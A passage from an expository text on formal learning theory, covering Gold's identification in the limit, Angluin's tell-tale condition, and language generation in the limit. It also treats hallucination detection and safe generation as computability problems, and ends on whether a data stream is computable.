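A *language* in this model is any set of sentences, and a sentence is a finite string of symbols or a number that encodes one. The learner knows a countable *class* of languages, and one language in the class is the target. The data stream is a *text* for the target, an infinite list that contains every sentence of the language at least once and nothing else. The sentences can come in any order and repeat, so even a language with a single sentence has a text.

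After each sentence the learner conjectures a language, and nobody tells it whether the conjecture is right. A method identifies the class in the limit if, for every language in the class and every text for that language, it eventually conjectures that language and never changes its conjecture again. Gold also considered a richer source of data, an *informant*, which lists every possible string and labels each one as belonging to the language or not.

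A method can learn any single language by conjecturing it every time, so learnability is a property of classes of languages. A method can identify the class of all finite languages from text by always conjecturing the set of sentences seen so far. Once every sentence of the target language has appeared, this conjecture is correct and never changes.

Adding one infinite language to the class of all finite languages makes the class impossible to identify. Let the sentences of the infinite language be s1, s2, s3 and so on, and suppose that a method identifies every finite language. A demon repeats s1 until the method conjectures {s1}, which it must eventually do because s1 repeated forever is a text for that language. The demon then repeats s2 until the method conjectures {s1, s2}, and so on. Every sentence of the infinite language appears, so the demon has produced a text for it. But the method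 conjectures one finite language after another and never settles on the infinite one.

The argument applies to ideal methods as well as computable ones. It rules out identifying the class of regular languages, for example, because that class includes all finite languages and many infinite ones. A regular language is one that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognize. Johnson (2004) describes how cognitive scientists have used the theorem to argue that knowledge of grammar is innate, but the theorem does not entail this, as Clark and Lappin (2011) reply.

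The difficulty arises because a text can show that a sentence belongs to the language but never that one does not. "The language is L" means that every item in the text is a sentence of L and every sentence of L appears somewhere in the text. This is a Π2 condition. By Kelly's theorem, an ideal method can identify a class of languages exactly when each such hypothesis is also Σ2, assuming the stream is a text for some language in the class. Gold's proof shows that the hypothesis for the infinite language is not Σ2 under this assumption.

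### Why an informant is enough

With an informant, a method can go through a list of the languages in the class and always conjecture the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Learning theorists call this *identification by enumeration*. A wrong language differs from the target on at least one string, which the informant eventually labels. The claim "the language is L" is therefore refutable with certainty, so the method settles on the target just as the list method in the proof of Kelly's theorem settles on the first true claim.

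If the class consists of the finite languages plus one infinite language, the method can conjecture the infinite one until a label contradicts it, and from then on conjecture the set of strings labelled correct so far. Letting the method choose which strings are labelled would not make more classes identifiable, because the informant eventually labels every string.

An ideal method can identify any countable class from an informant. A computable method that identifies by enumeration also needs a program that decides, for every n, whether a given string belongs to the nth language in the list. Such a program exists for the regular languages, but not for the class of all decidable languages.

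If the data come from a text, the procedure can get stuck on a language that properly contains the target and comes earlier in the list, because no sentence in the text ever refutes it. To prevent this, the list would have to put every language before any larger language that contains it. This is impossible for Gold's class, since infinitely many finite languages would have to come before the infinite one.

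Restricting the order of the sentences can make up for the lack of labels. Gold considered texts generated by primitive recursive functions, which are, roughly, functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. If every text is generated this way, a computable method can identify every language whose sentences some program can list. The method goes through a list of all primitive recursive functions, finds the first that agrees with the text so far, and conjectures the language it generates. Each new sentence can rule out a wrong function, just as each new value can when the task is to learn a computable function from its values.

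### Tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that an ideal method can identify a countable class of languages from arbitrary texts exactly when every language in the class has a tell-tale. A *tell-tale* for a language L is a finite set of sentences of L that no language in the class contains if that language is a proper subset of L.

The languages {n, n + 1, n + 2, ...}, one for each number n, form a class that meets this condition. The set {n} is a tell-tale for the language that starts at n, because every smaller language in the class omits n. A method can identify the class by conjecturing the language that starts at the smallest number seen so far. Identification by enumeration fails however the list is ordered, because the first language on the list contains others in the class, and a text for one of those never refutes it.

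A small change to identification by enumeration makes it work for every class with tell-tales. The modified method conjectures the first language in the list that contains every sentence seen so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. The target eventually passes this test and continues to pass it. If a wrong language earlier in the list lacks some sentence of the target, it is ruled out once that sentence appears. If it contains the whole target, its tell-tale includes a sentence outside the target, since otherwise the target would be a smaller language that contains the tell-tale. That sentence never appears, so the method never conjectures the larger language.

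The converse relies on *locking sequences*, an idea that *The Tolerant Learning Hierarchy for C.E. Sets* (Cipriani, Ritter and San Mauro, 2026) credits to Lenore and Manuel Blum. If a method identifies L, there is a finite sequence of sentences of L after which it conjectures L and keeps doing so, whatever further sentences of L it sees. Otherwise, one could go through a text for L and, after each sentence, insert more sentences of L that lead the method to conjecture something other than L. The result would still be a text for L, but the method would not settle on L. The sentences in a locking sequence form a tell-tale. If a proper subset of L in the class contained them all, one of its texts could begin with the locking sequence, and the method would conjecture L forever on that text.

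Every language in a class has a tell-tale if each sentence belongs to only finitely many of the class's languages. A tell-tale for L can consist of any one sentence of L and, for each smaller language in the class that contains it, a sentence of L that the smaller language lacks. This set is finite because only finitely many languages contain the first sentence. Angluin's *pattern languages* meet the condition. The pattern 0xx, for example, produces every string that consists of a 0 followed by a nonempty string written twice. A pattern is never longer than the strings it produces, so each string fits only finitely many patterns, if patterns that differ only in variable names count as the same.

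### Classes without tell-tales

A class can fail Angluin's condition even if it contains no finite languages. One example, from Charikar and colleagues, consists of the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. The full set has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers leaves out some i, and the set of all integers except i is a smaller language in the class that contains the finite set.

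The demon fixes an order for the integers, such as 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, …, and chooses one to leave out, say 5. It presents the others in order until the method conjectures "all integers except 5". It then presents the earliest integer that has not yet appeared, chooses a new one to leave out, and continues. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is the full set, but the method conjectures something else infinitely often.

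Charikar and colleagues let the method offer several conjectures at a time, and it succeeds if, from some point on, at least one of them is always right. Two conjectures are enough for the class made up of the full set of integers and every set that leaves out one integer. One conjecture is always the full set, and the other is the set of all integers except the first that has not appeared. In general, k conjectures are enough exactly when the class is a union of k classes that are each identifiable with one. Here, the sets that leave out one integer form an identifiable class, since none contains another, and the full set forms a second. If the class also includes every set that leaves out two integers, two conjectures are no longer enough.

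In the standard statistical problem of sorting items into two categories, a list of conjectures does not help in this way, because a learner can test the conjectures on more data and keep the one with the fewest errors. A text does not allow this test, because a conjectured language that is too large never conflicts with the data. The problem remains even if sentences are drawn independently from a probability distribution over the target language. The chance of a wrong conjecture can then fall exponentially for an identifiable class, but for any other class no method can guarantee that it tends to zero.

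Cipriani and his coauthors relax the standard in another way, by specifying which languages count as close enough to the target. If finitely many errors are acceptable, the class of integers becomes trivial to identify, because a method can always conjecture the full set. Gold's class remains impossible to identify, because an infinite language differs from any finite one in infinitely many sentences. Cipriani and his coauthors prove a version of Angluin's theorem for each standard of closeness, in which a tell-tale has to exclude only the smaller languages that are not close enough.

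These limits apply to identifying the language. A method that only has to generate new correct sentences can succeed on every countable class of infinite languages.

### The topology of tell-tales

Baltag and colleagues express Angluin's condition in topological terms. The points of their space are the possible states of the world, here the languages in the class. Each basic open set represents a finite body of evidence and consists of all languages in the class that contain a given finite set of sentences. A state is *locally closed* if the set containing only that state is the intersection of an open set and a closed set. They prove that a method can always identify the actual state in the limit exactly when there are countably many possible states and each is locally closed.

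The smallest closed set that contains L consists of L and all the languages in the class that are proper subsets of L, since a text for any of them never refutes L. So L is locally closed exactly when some open set contains L and excludes all those subsets. If L has a tell-tale, the set of languages that contain all the tell-tale's sentences is such an open set.

A tell-tale simplifies the hypothesis about the text in the same way. "The language is L" becomes equivalent to "every sentence of the tell-tale appears, and no sentence outside L does". The first part is verifiable because it requires only finitely many sentences to appear, instead of infinitely many. The second part is refutable, so the conjunction is Δ2.

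The number of possibilities must be countable because there are only countably many finite sequences of observations, and each can lock a method onto at most one possibility.

An agent who ranks possibilities by plausibility can solve every solvable problem, but Baltag and colleagues conclude that this requires allowing the agent's beliefs to be jointly inconsistent at times. The languages {n, n + 1, n + 2, ...} are an example. The agent can identify this class only by ranking each smaller language above the larger ones, which leaves no most plausible language at the start. Before seeing any data, the agent believes of each number that it is not in the language, and these beliefs cannot all be true. The inconsistency disappears at the first observation. If the number is 7, only the languages that start at 7 or earlier remain, and the one that starts at 7 is the most plausible.

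### Conjectures as programs

A computable method cannot output an infinite language, so it outputs a program that lists the language's sentences. Angluin showed that, for classes in which a program can decide membership in each language, a computable method can identify the class if and only if some program can list a tell-tale for each language. The program does not have to indicate when a tell-tale is complete, because the method can use the part listed so far, and any conjecture based on an incomplete tell-tale is temporary.

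Many programs list the same language, which allows a more lenient standard. *Behaviourally correct* learning requires all but finitely many conjectures to be right, but lets the method switch forever between different programs for the right language. For ideal methods, meeting this standard is no easier than limit learning, because an ideal method can recognize which programs are equivalent and always output the first of them, which a computable method cannot do in general.

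*Learning Theory in the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Beros, 2013) gives a class that separates the two standards. For each number x, let Lx be the language {x, x + 1, x + 2, ...}. Let Hx be the part of Lx that ends at x + c, where c is the number of outputs that program x ever lists. If program x lists infinitely many outputs, Hx is all of Lx.

A behaviourally correct method takes the smallest number seen so far as x and runs program x for longer and longer. It conjectures Hx if the number of outputs so far is at least the gap between the smallest and largest numbers seen, and Lx otherwise. When the two languages differ, it eventually settles on the right one. When they are the same, it may keep alternating, but both conjectures are right.

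No computable method can identify the class in the limit. If one could, a program could list a finite tell-tale for each Lx. Let m be the largest number in that tell-tale. If program x lists at least m − x outputs, then Hx contains the tell-tale, so it cannot be smaller than Lx and must equal it. Program x would therefore list infinitely many outputs exactly when it lists at least m − x. A program could then decide in the limit whether a given program lists infinitely many outputs. This is impossible because the question is arithmetical Π2 and not Δ2. An ideal method can identify the class, because the tell-tales exist even though no program can list them.

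### Recognizing a learnable class

So far, the hierarchies have graded hypotheses about a data stream. Beros uses the arithmetical hierarchy to grade a question about programs instead. Given a program that lists the sentences of every language in a class, can any computable method learn that class from text? Each program has a code number, so the programs that describe learnable classes correspond to a set of numbers, and this set has a level in the hierarchy. The level measures how hard it is to recognize that a class is learnable, not how hard it is to learn a language in the class.

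The table shows both uses. The middle column covers hypotheses of the form "the language is L" and ideal methods, and the last column gives Beros's results for computable methods. *Finite learning* is the strictest standard. The method may wait before making a conjecture, but its first conjecture must be right.

| Standard of success | Borel level that every hypothesis about the text must have | Arithmetical level of "is this class learnable?" |
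|---|---|---|
| Finite learning | Δ1 | Σ3 |
| Limit learning | Δ2 | Σ4 |
| Behaviourally correct learning | Δ2 | Σ5 |

Beros proves that each question in the last column is *complete* for its level, which means that it belongs to the level and that a program can translate any other question at that level into it. It therefore belongs to no lower level. The results apply to *uniformly computably enumerable* classes, those for which a single program can list the sentences of all the languages. A question about a wider range of classes is at least as hard as the same question about a narrower one.

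Part of the complexity comes from checking that a conjecture is right. That two programs list the same language is a Π2 condition, because for every sentence that either program lists, there must be a stage at which the other lists it too.

For finite learning, the full question is whether a computable method can meet two requirements. For every language in the class, the method must make a conjecture on some finite sequence of the language's sentences. Its first conjecture on any finite sequence from a language in the class must also be correct. Both requirements are Π2, and the existential quantifier over methods makes the question Σ3. If a method meets both requirements, a modified version that also tries rearrangements of the sentences seen so far succeeds on every text.

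Limit learning depends on entire texts, which are infinite sequences, and the arithmetical hierarchy does not allow quantifying over those. But Lenore and Manuel Blum proved that if a computable method can identify a class from all computable texts, some computable method can identify it from all texts. So it is enough to quantify over programs that generate texts, and programs can be coded as numbers. The condition "if this program generates a text for this language, the method settles on a right conjecture" is Δ3. Requiring it for every program and every language gives Π3, and requiring that such a method exist raises this to Σ4.

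Beros proves a similar result for behaviourally correct learning, with limit computable texts in place of computable ones. If a class is not learnable in this sense, every computable method fails on some limit computable text for a language in the class. Describing such a text takes one more quantifier alternation than describing a computable one, because for every position there must be a stage after which the program's guess about that position no longer changes. This raises the learnability question to Σ5.

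Beros uses the class of languages Lx and Hx to prove that limit learning requires Σ4. Given any Σ4 claim, a program can construct a class that is unlearnable if the claim is false, because it includes all these languages. If the claim is true, the program produces only finite pieces of them from some point on, and the class is learnable.

Every class that is learnable in the limit is also learnable in the more lenient, behaviourally correct sense, but recognizing the classes that meet this more lenient standard is one level harder, at Σ5. The recognition problem is also at Σ5 when a method must settle on a single program but that program may be wrong about finitely many sentences.

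### Families of algebraic structures

Bazhenov, Cipriani and San Mauro (2021), in *Learning Algebraic Structures with the Help of Borel Equivalence Relations*, replace languages with structures such as orderings, rings and graphs. An ideal learner sees larger and larger finite parts of a structure whose elements have arbitrary names, and has to settle on its *isomorphism type*, meaning what the structure is like apart from the names. The data include negative facts, as with an informant, but a finite part of a structure may be compatible with many types.

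For example, no method can tell in the limit whether an ordering is a copy of the natural numbers or of all the integers. A demon keeps adding elements at the top until the method conjectures the natural numbers, then adds one element at the bottom and repeats the process. If the method conjectures the natural numbers only finitely often, the ordering is a copy of the natural numbers, and the method fails to settle on that answer. If it does so infinitely often, the ordering extends forever in both directions and is a copy of the integers, so the method again fails to settle on the right answer.

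The natural numbers and the negative integers, by contrast, form a learnable pair. *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures* (Bazhenov, Cipriani and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that compares how long the current lowest element has been lowest with how long the current highest has been highest. In a copy of the natural numbers, the true lowest element eventually appears and stays lowest, while new elements keep replacing the highest.

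A family of structures of different isomorphism types is learnable exactly when each structure satisfies a Σ2 sentence that is false of all the others. These sentences may combine infinitely many conditions. The natural numbers and the negative integers form a learnable pair because "there is an element below all others" is true only of the natural numbers, and "there is an element above all others" is true only of the negative integers. The natural numbers and the integers do not, because no Σ2 sentence is true of the integers and false of the natural numbers. The sentence "for every element, there is a lower one" distinguishes them, but it is Π2. For finite learning, the corresponding sentences are Σ1.

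As with languages, how hard it is to recognize a learnable family is a separate question. Cipriani and Rossegger (2025), in *Uniformity in Learning Structures*, represent a family as an infinite list of structures, which an infinite sequence can encode. The learnable families then form a set of infinite sequences, so one can ask whether that set is Borel.

The answer depends on whether the list may contain several copies of the same structure. If it may, the set is Σ11-complete and therefore not Borel. A Σ11 condition begins with a "there is" that ranges over infinite sequences instead of numbers. If all the structures in the list must have different types, the set is Borel.

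The extra complexity comes from how the test for learnability treats copies. The test requires each structure in the list to have finitely many elements whose properties distinguish it from every other structure in the list, except its own copies. Saying that two structures are copies requires quantifying over complete matchings between their elements, which are infinite objects. If the list contains no copies, the exception is unnecessary, and quantifiers over numbers are enough.

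To prove completeness, Cipriani and Rossegger turn any Σ11 question into a list that alternates between two orderings. If the answer is yes, the two orderings have the same order type, so the family is trivially learnable. If the answer is no, they have different order types but satisfy exactly the same Σ2 sentences, so no method can tell them apart. Deciding whether a family is learnable is therefore as hard as deciding whether two structures are isomorphic.

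Repetition also complicates the relation between limit learning and behaviourally correct learning. An ideal method that conjectures positions in the list might switch forever between copies of the same structure. Cipriani and Rossegger prove that the same families are learnable by either standard, but that no function can convert every behaviourally correct method into one that settles unless the function is also given the family. Suppose the original method never conjectures the same position twice, and the converted method settles on position N. Replacing the structure at N with one of a different type causes at most one error in the original method, which still succeeds, but makes the converted method wrong forever.

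Learnability can also fall outside the Borel sets for reasons other than copies. Rossegger, Slaman and Steifer (2024), in *Learning Equivalence Relations on Polish Spaces*, study learners that observe an infinite sequence and must settle on an equivalent one from a given list. They prove that the set of Borel definitions of "equivalent" that make this possible is Π11-complete (Π11 conditions begin with a "for all" over infinite sequences) and therefore not Borel. The result holds even if the definitions are restricted to level Π2 and the learners must be computable.

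## Generating new sentences and detecting false ones

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a huge collection of text and then produces its own text, without ever having to name the language it has learned. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) adapted Gold's model to this task. The learner still knows a countable class of languages and sees a text for one of them, the target. But after each sentence it sees, it outputs a sentence instead of a conjecture about the language.

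A method *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, every sentence it outputs belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the text. The method receives no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. Every language in the class must be infinite, because a finite one would run out of new sentences.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable class of infinite languages, including classes that no method can identify. For example, generating is easy for the class containing the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. At step t, a method can output an integer greater than t and every integer seen so far. If the target leaves out 5, every output from the fifth step on is greater than 5 and therefore in the target.

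### Choosing a small enough language

For other classes, the method has to choose a language to generate from. If it always uses the first language on a list that fits the text, it can get stuck on one that is too large, just as identification by enumeration can.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method is therefore biased toward smaller languages. They call a language *critical* if it contains every sentence seen so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. At step t, the method takes the last critical language among the first t on the list and outputs that language's first sentence that has not yet appeared.

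Suppose the list is L1 (the positive integers), L2 (the multiples of 3) and L3 (the even numbers). The target is L3, and the text begins 6, 12, 18, 2.

| Step | New item | Critical languages considered | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | L1 | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 12 | L1, L2 | 3 (wrong) |
| 3 | 18 | L1, L2 | 3 (wrong) |
| 4 | 2 | L1, L3 | 4 (right) |

At step 3, L3 contains all the numbers seen, but it is not critical because it is not a subset of L2. The number 2 then rules out L2. From step 4 on, the method outputs the smallest even number that has not appeared, which is always right.

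The general proof is similar. Suppose the target is in position z on the list. Any earlier language that lacks a sentence of the target is ruled out when that sentence appears. There are finitely many earlier languages, so eventually all those that remain contain the whole target, which makes the target critical. Once this has happened and the method has reached step z, where it starts considering the target, it generates either from the target or from a later critical language. A later critical language must be a subset of the target, so the output is correct in both cases.

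Generation is easier than identification. Gold's demon exploits an identification method's inability to distinguish a language from its subsets. This inability does not harm a generator, because every sentence of a subset is also a sentence of the target language.

An ideal method can check directly whether one language is a subset of another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also give a computable version, which needs only a program that decides whether a sentence belongs to the nth language. This version compares languages up to a finite bound and raises the bound as it searches for a new sentence.

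The proof relies on the target having a position on the list, so it does not extend to uncountable classes. For example, if the class contains all infinite sets of positive integers, a demon can present new numbers forever while avoiding every number the method has output. The numbers it presents make up the target, so every output is wrong. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that for some classes a demon can prevent even a single correct output.

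### Covering only a sliver of the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can be right forever while producing very little of the target. Let Tn be the language that contains the numbers from 1 to n and all multiples of 10ⁿ. The list starts with the set of all positive integers, which is the target, followed by T1, T2, T3 and so on. The text is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. Once the text reaches any n from 2 up, the last critical language is Tn, and the method outputs its first unseen member, 10ⁿ. The full sequence of outputs is 2, 10, 100, 100, 1,000, 1,000 and so on. All are correct, but they make up a vanishing share of the positive integers.

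Researchers compare this to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of its possible outputs. The opposite failure corresponds to *hallucination*, in which a language model produces plausible but false statements. Covering more of the language reduces the risk of mode collapse but increases the risk of hallucination.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, considered generators that can, after some finite time, list all the remaining sentences of the target. An ideal method could use such a generator to identify the target, because the sentences already seen and those the generator lists make up the whole language. So no such generator exists for classes without tell-tales. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, found similar limits when the sentences of the text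 come from a probability distribution.

In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) ask instead what share of the target a method can cover. They list the target's sentences in a fixed order and find the share of the first N that the method ever outputs. The *lower density* of the outputs is the largest number d such that, for every value less than d, this share stays above that value once N is large enough.

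No method can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows the target. A demon can always present the first sentence on the list that neither side has used, and so take at least half of any initial stretch before the method does. Kleinberg and Wei first found a method that guarantees 1/8 for every countable class. Later in 2025, their *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* raised the guarantee to 1/2.

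The main idea is to return to larger languages infinitely often, but only when the evidence makes it safe enough. In the example, a better generator can track the run of consecutive numbers, starting at 1, that have appeared in the text so far. Each time this run grows, the generator takes one risk by outputting the number just after it. Otherwise, it generates from the small language as before. If the target is T7, the run stops at 7, so the generator takes only finitely many risks. If the target is the full set, the run grows forever, and on the text above the generator outputs every number from 2 on.

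A method that has to name the language it generates from cannot always avoid naming the small languages. In the example, a demon can present a text for some Tn until the method names Tn, which it eventually must. The demon then switches to a later language that contains everything shown so far, and repeats this forever, making sure that every number eventually appears. The target is then the full set, but the method keeps naming languages that cover less and less of it. Kleinberg and Wei also have a method that names exactly the right language infinitely often, so on such classes its conjectures keep switching between the whole target and tiny parts of it.

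### The topology of breadth

The languages T1, T2, T3 and so on approach the full set, in the sense that each number belongs to all of them from some point on. Kleinberg and Wei make this precise with a topology on the class. A basic open set consists of all languages in the class that contain a given finite set of sentences and are subsets of a given language. A language is isolated, meaning that some open set contains it and no other language, exactly when it has a tell-tale. An ideal method can therefore identify a countable class exactly when all its languages are isolated. Kleinberg and Wei also show that, in a different topology, Angluin's condition is the separation property T_D, which requires every point to be locally closed. Baltag and colleagues had already found this condition.

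A class that no method can identify may be slightly or much more complicated than an identifiable one. The *Cantor–Bendixson rank* measures this by counting the rounds of a process that removes the isolated languages, then those isolated among the rest, and so on. In the example, the first round removes every Tn and the second removes the full set.

The rank does not affect the best guarantee for lower density, but it matters when breadth also has to be local. Suppose a generator outputs every positive integer except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for each k. Its lower density is 1, although it leaves out longer and longer stretches. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore use *lower Banach density*, which measures the share of the target covered in every long stretch, wherever it begins. If sentences with similar meanings are close together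 in the order, such a gap is a whole topic that the generator omits.

When sentences are arranged on a line, a method can still guarantee a density of 1/2 for every class of finite rank. But for some classes of infinite rank, every method that generates in the limit leaves arbitrarily long stretches almost empty. If the sentences are points in a space of two or more dimensions and the stretches are boxes, a demon can force a density of zero even when the class contains only one language. The geometry of the boxes causes this, since the language is already known.

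### Detecting hallucinations

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study whether a program can determine whether a language model hallucinates. They treat the true statements as the target language and let G be the set of statements the model can output. A detector sees a text of true statements and can check whether any given statement belongs to G. After each new statement in the text, it gives a verdict on whether G contains anything false. It succeeds if its verdicts settle on the right answer.

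Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists for a countable class exactly when some method can identify the class. Given such a method, a detector can go through all statements in a fixed order, looking for one that belongs to G but not to the language the method currently conjectures. The method eventually conjectures the right language, and the detector then finds a false statement if there is one.

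For the converse, a method can run the detector on each candidate language as if it were G. It conjectures the first language on the list that contains every statement seen so far and that the detector currently classifies as free of hallucination. Every language listed before the target either lacks a true statement and eventually fails the first test, or properly contains the target and eventually fails the second, so the method settles on the target.

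The demon that prevents identification of the class of integers also defeats detection. If G is the set of all integers, the demon moves on to leaving out a different integer each time the detector reports a hallucination. Every integer eventually appears, so G contains nothing false, but the detector reports hallucinations infinitely often. (The paper's own example of an impossible class, the multiples of each positive integer, is mistaken. The smallest member of each language is a tell-tale, so detection is possible.)

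In the terms of Kelly's theorem, "the model hallucinates" means that some member of G never appears in the text. This is a Σ2 hypothesis, so a detector can verify it in the limit for any class. The detector tracks the first member of G that has not yet appeared. It outputs "hallucinates" until that member appears, then outputs "does not hallucinate" once and moves on to the next missing member. If the model is always truthful and G is infinite, this detector never settles on an answer.

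The difficulty comes from asking about infinitely many statements at once. For a single statement, a detector can output "false" until the statement appears in the text and "true" from then on. It changes its answer at most once and is correct in the limit for every class. But it is useless in practice, because it labels every true statement false until the text contains it.

Detection becomes possible for every class if the detector also receives false examples labelled as such, as Gold's informant provides. The detector can output "does not hallucinate" until it finds a statement in G with the label "false". The labels lower the hypothesis that the model hallucinates from Σ2 to Σ1, so one such statement is enough to confirm it.

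Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs help train it. The support is limited because the detector in the proof recognizes a false statement only after receiving the label for that statement, and the theorem assumes that every statement eventually gets a label. Human raters label only a finite number of outputs, so a real detector has to generalize from those.

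### Avoiding harmful sentences

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, add a second unknown language H, which contains the harmful sentences. The method sees sentences from the target K and from H, each labeled with the language it comes from. A sentence that belongs to both eventually appears with both labels. The *safe language* consists of the sentences in K but not in H. If this language is infinite, the method must eventually output only new safe sentences. If it is finite or empty, the method must settle on a special symbol that means "nothing safe to output".

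No method can identify the safe language in every case. In the paper's example, K is the set of all integers, and H contains 0, the positive even numbers, and either all the negative integers or only those down to some limit. Whenever the method outputs the safe language that fits the harmful numbers shown so far, a demon reveals one more negative integer as harmful. If this continues forever, all the negative integers are harmful and only the positive odd numbers are safe, but the method never settles on that answer. It fails even though every harmful number is eventually labeled, because a number known to be in K may still turn out to be harmful.

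The paper's main theorem is that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. In the published proof, a learner uses a safe generator to find out which candidate languages contain which others, sorts the candidates with smaller languages first, and conjectures the first one that fits the text. This procedure is not enough for identification, because even an ideal learner that knows all these inclusions in advance cannot identify every class. For instance, when the target is the set of all integers, there may always be a smaller candidate that the text has not yet ruled out.

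The theorem follows from the result on hallucination detection. Let K be the set of a model's possible outputs and H the set of true statements. The "safe" sentences are the model's false statements, and a safe generator has to settle on the special symbol when there are none. It must also do so when there are finitely many, but this case can be removed by replacing each statement with infinitely many numbered copies, so that there are either no false statements or infinitely many. A safe generator could therefore serve as a hallucination detector, and a detector makes identification possible.

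A method can also fail when safe elements exist. Suppose K is the set of positive integers and H is the set of even ones, so the odd numbers are safe. A demon can pick a number n and present the data as if K contained only the even numbers and the numbers up to n, and H only the multiples of 4 and the even numbers up to n. If those languages are also candidates, the method must eventually output an even number above n that is not a multiple of 4. The demon then picks a larger n that covers everything it has shown, and repeats the process. In the limit, it has shown every positive integer as a member of K and every even number as a member of H, and the method has output harmful numbers infinitely often.

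For computable methods, safe generation can fail even when K and H are known. The obstacle is deciding whether the safe language is infinite. This is an arithmetical Π2 question and in general not Δ2, so no program can decide it even in the limit. Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue instead that no program can decide whether the safe language is empty, but a program can decide that in the limit by answering "empty" until it finds a safe sentence.

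In the first of two easier cases, every possible K contains infinitely many sentences outside every possible H, and safe generation is always possible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method eventually chooses subsets of K. For H, the method can use the first language on the list that contains all the harmful sentences seen so far. It may settle on a language larger than H, but this only excludes some safe sentences, and the assumption guarantees that others remain.

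Safe generation is also possible if K and H have only finitely many sentences in common. All of these eventually appear in the text, after which a method that outputs only new sentences of K avoids them. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that safe generation is achievable when harm is defined narrowly, but that a very broad definition can make the task intractable.

### Order, deadlines and probabilities

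The positive theorems hold for every order of the text, including any order in which a real model might receive its data. The negative theorems are weaker evidence about practice, because they show only that each method fails on some order. Karbasi and colleagues say their results carry over to randomly generated data, but a class that no detector can handle completely may still include many languages that present no difficulty.

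Real data are also incomplete, whereas a text contains every sentence of the target. Kleinberg and Wei show that some method generates in the limit for every countable class even if the data include only an infinite part of the target. If that part has lower density α in the target, the method can guarantee outputs with lower density α/2.

The method in these proofs keeps the whole text in memory. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that see only the current sentence. These still succeed for every countable class of infinite languages, under a mild restriction on how the text lists the target. Without such a restriction, there is a class of three languages on which every generator that remembers only its previous choice of language fails.

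Generation in the limit also has no deadline, so a method may output nonsense for its first trillion steps and still succeed. For finite classes, Kleinberg and Mullainathan bound the number of different sentences a method needs to see. Let m be the largest number of sentences shared by any group of languages in the class that has only finitely many sentences in common. After m + 1 different sentences, the languages that fit the text must have infinitely many sentences in common, and the method can safely output any of these. In the example with three languages, it could have output multiples of 6 from the start. Identification has no such bound, even for the class containing only L1 and L3, because a text for L1 can begin with any number of even numbers.

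An ideal method can extend this idea to an infinite list. After n different sentences have appeared, it considers as many of the first n languages as it can while keeping m below n, and outputs a new sentence shared by those that fit the text. It succeeds once n is large enough for the target to be among the languages considered. The required n depends on the target but not on the order of the text. Since the target is unknown, there is no way to tell when n is large enough.

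The number may also exceed every computable bound, as Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) show for some simple classes in *Language Generation*. This can happen with context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. One can write two such grammars so that the only strings they share are records of the successive stages of one program's run. If the program halts, the number of shared strings is finite but grows with the running time. No computable function of a program's length bounds the running time of all programs that halt. A generator has no safe choice until the text has gone beyond the shared strings.

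Finally, the model has no probabilities. Every sentence is either in the language or not, the text contains no false sentences, and a successful generator eventually stops making errors. Real language models learn from text that includes falsehoods, and they continue to make mistakes. Panigrahi and colleagues allow a method to make errors forever, as long as their share of all outputs stays below some limit in the long run. This does not help with countable classes, all of which can already be generated with finitely many errors. For uncountable classes, every increase in the permitted error rate makes more classes generable. A low error rate can still be misleading, because a method can achieve it by repeating a few correct sentences while most of its distinct outputs are false.

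Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that language generation is possible without statistical regularities in the data. This is true under their definition of generation, which is easy to satisfy. A program that outputs "it is cold", "it is very cold", "it is very, very cold" and so on generates English in the limit without learning anything from the text.

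## Testing whether a data stream is computable

The swan question is Σ2 in both hierarchies, so a program can handle it as well as an ideal method can. Other questions have a higher arithmetical level than Borel level, and a learner that must be a program does worse on them than an ideal method does. One example is whether a data stream is *computable*, meaning that some program, given any n, outputs the stream's nth entry.

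Suppose a radio astronomer records a signal as an endless sequence of whole numbers and asks whether it is computable. There are uncountably many possible signals but only countably many programs, so most signals are uncomputable. No finite record settles the question, because any record could be followed by zeros forever, which would make the signal computable, or by a sequence that no program can generate.

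### An ideal method

A program is *total* if it gives an output for every n. An ideal method can have a list of all total programs built in. It starts with the first program and outputs "true" as long as the observations match that program's outputs. When an observation does not match, it outputs "false" and moves to the next program.

This is the procedure from the proof of Kelly's theorem, applied to the refutable claims "the first program generates the signal", "the second program generates the signal" and so on. The hypothesis that the signal is computable is the union of these claims, so it is Borel Σ2, and the procedure verifies it in the limit.

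No method can also refute the hypothesis in the limit. A demon sends zeros until the method outputs something other than "false". It then sends a number that differs from the first program's output for that position, and returns to sending zeros. The next time the method outputs something other than "false", the demon does the same with the second program, and so on. If this happens infinitely often, the stream differs from every computable stream, but the method does not settle on "false". If it happens only finitely often, the stream ends in zeros and is computable, but the method settles on "false".

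### Counting quantifiers

The hypothesis is that there is a program p such that, for every n, there is a number of steps within which p outputs the nth entry of the data stream. The quantifiers are "there is", "for every" and "there is", in that order, so the hypothesis is arithmetical Σ3.

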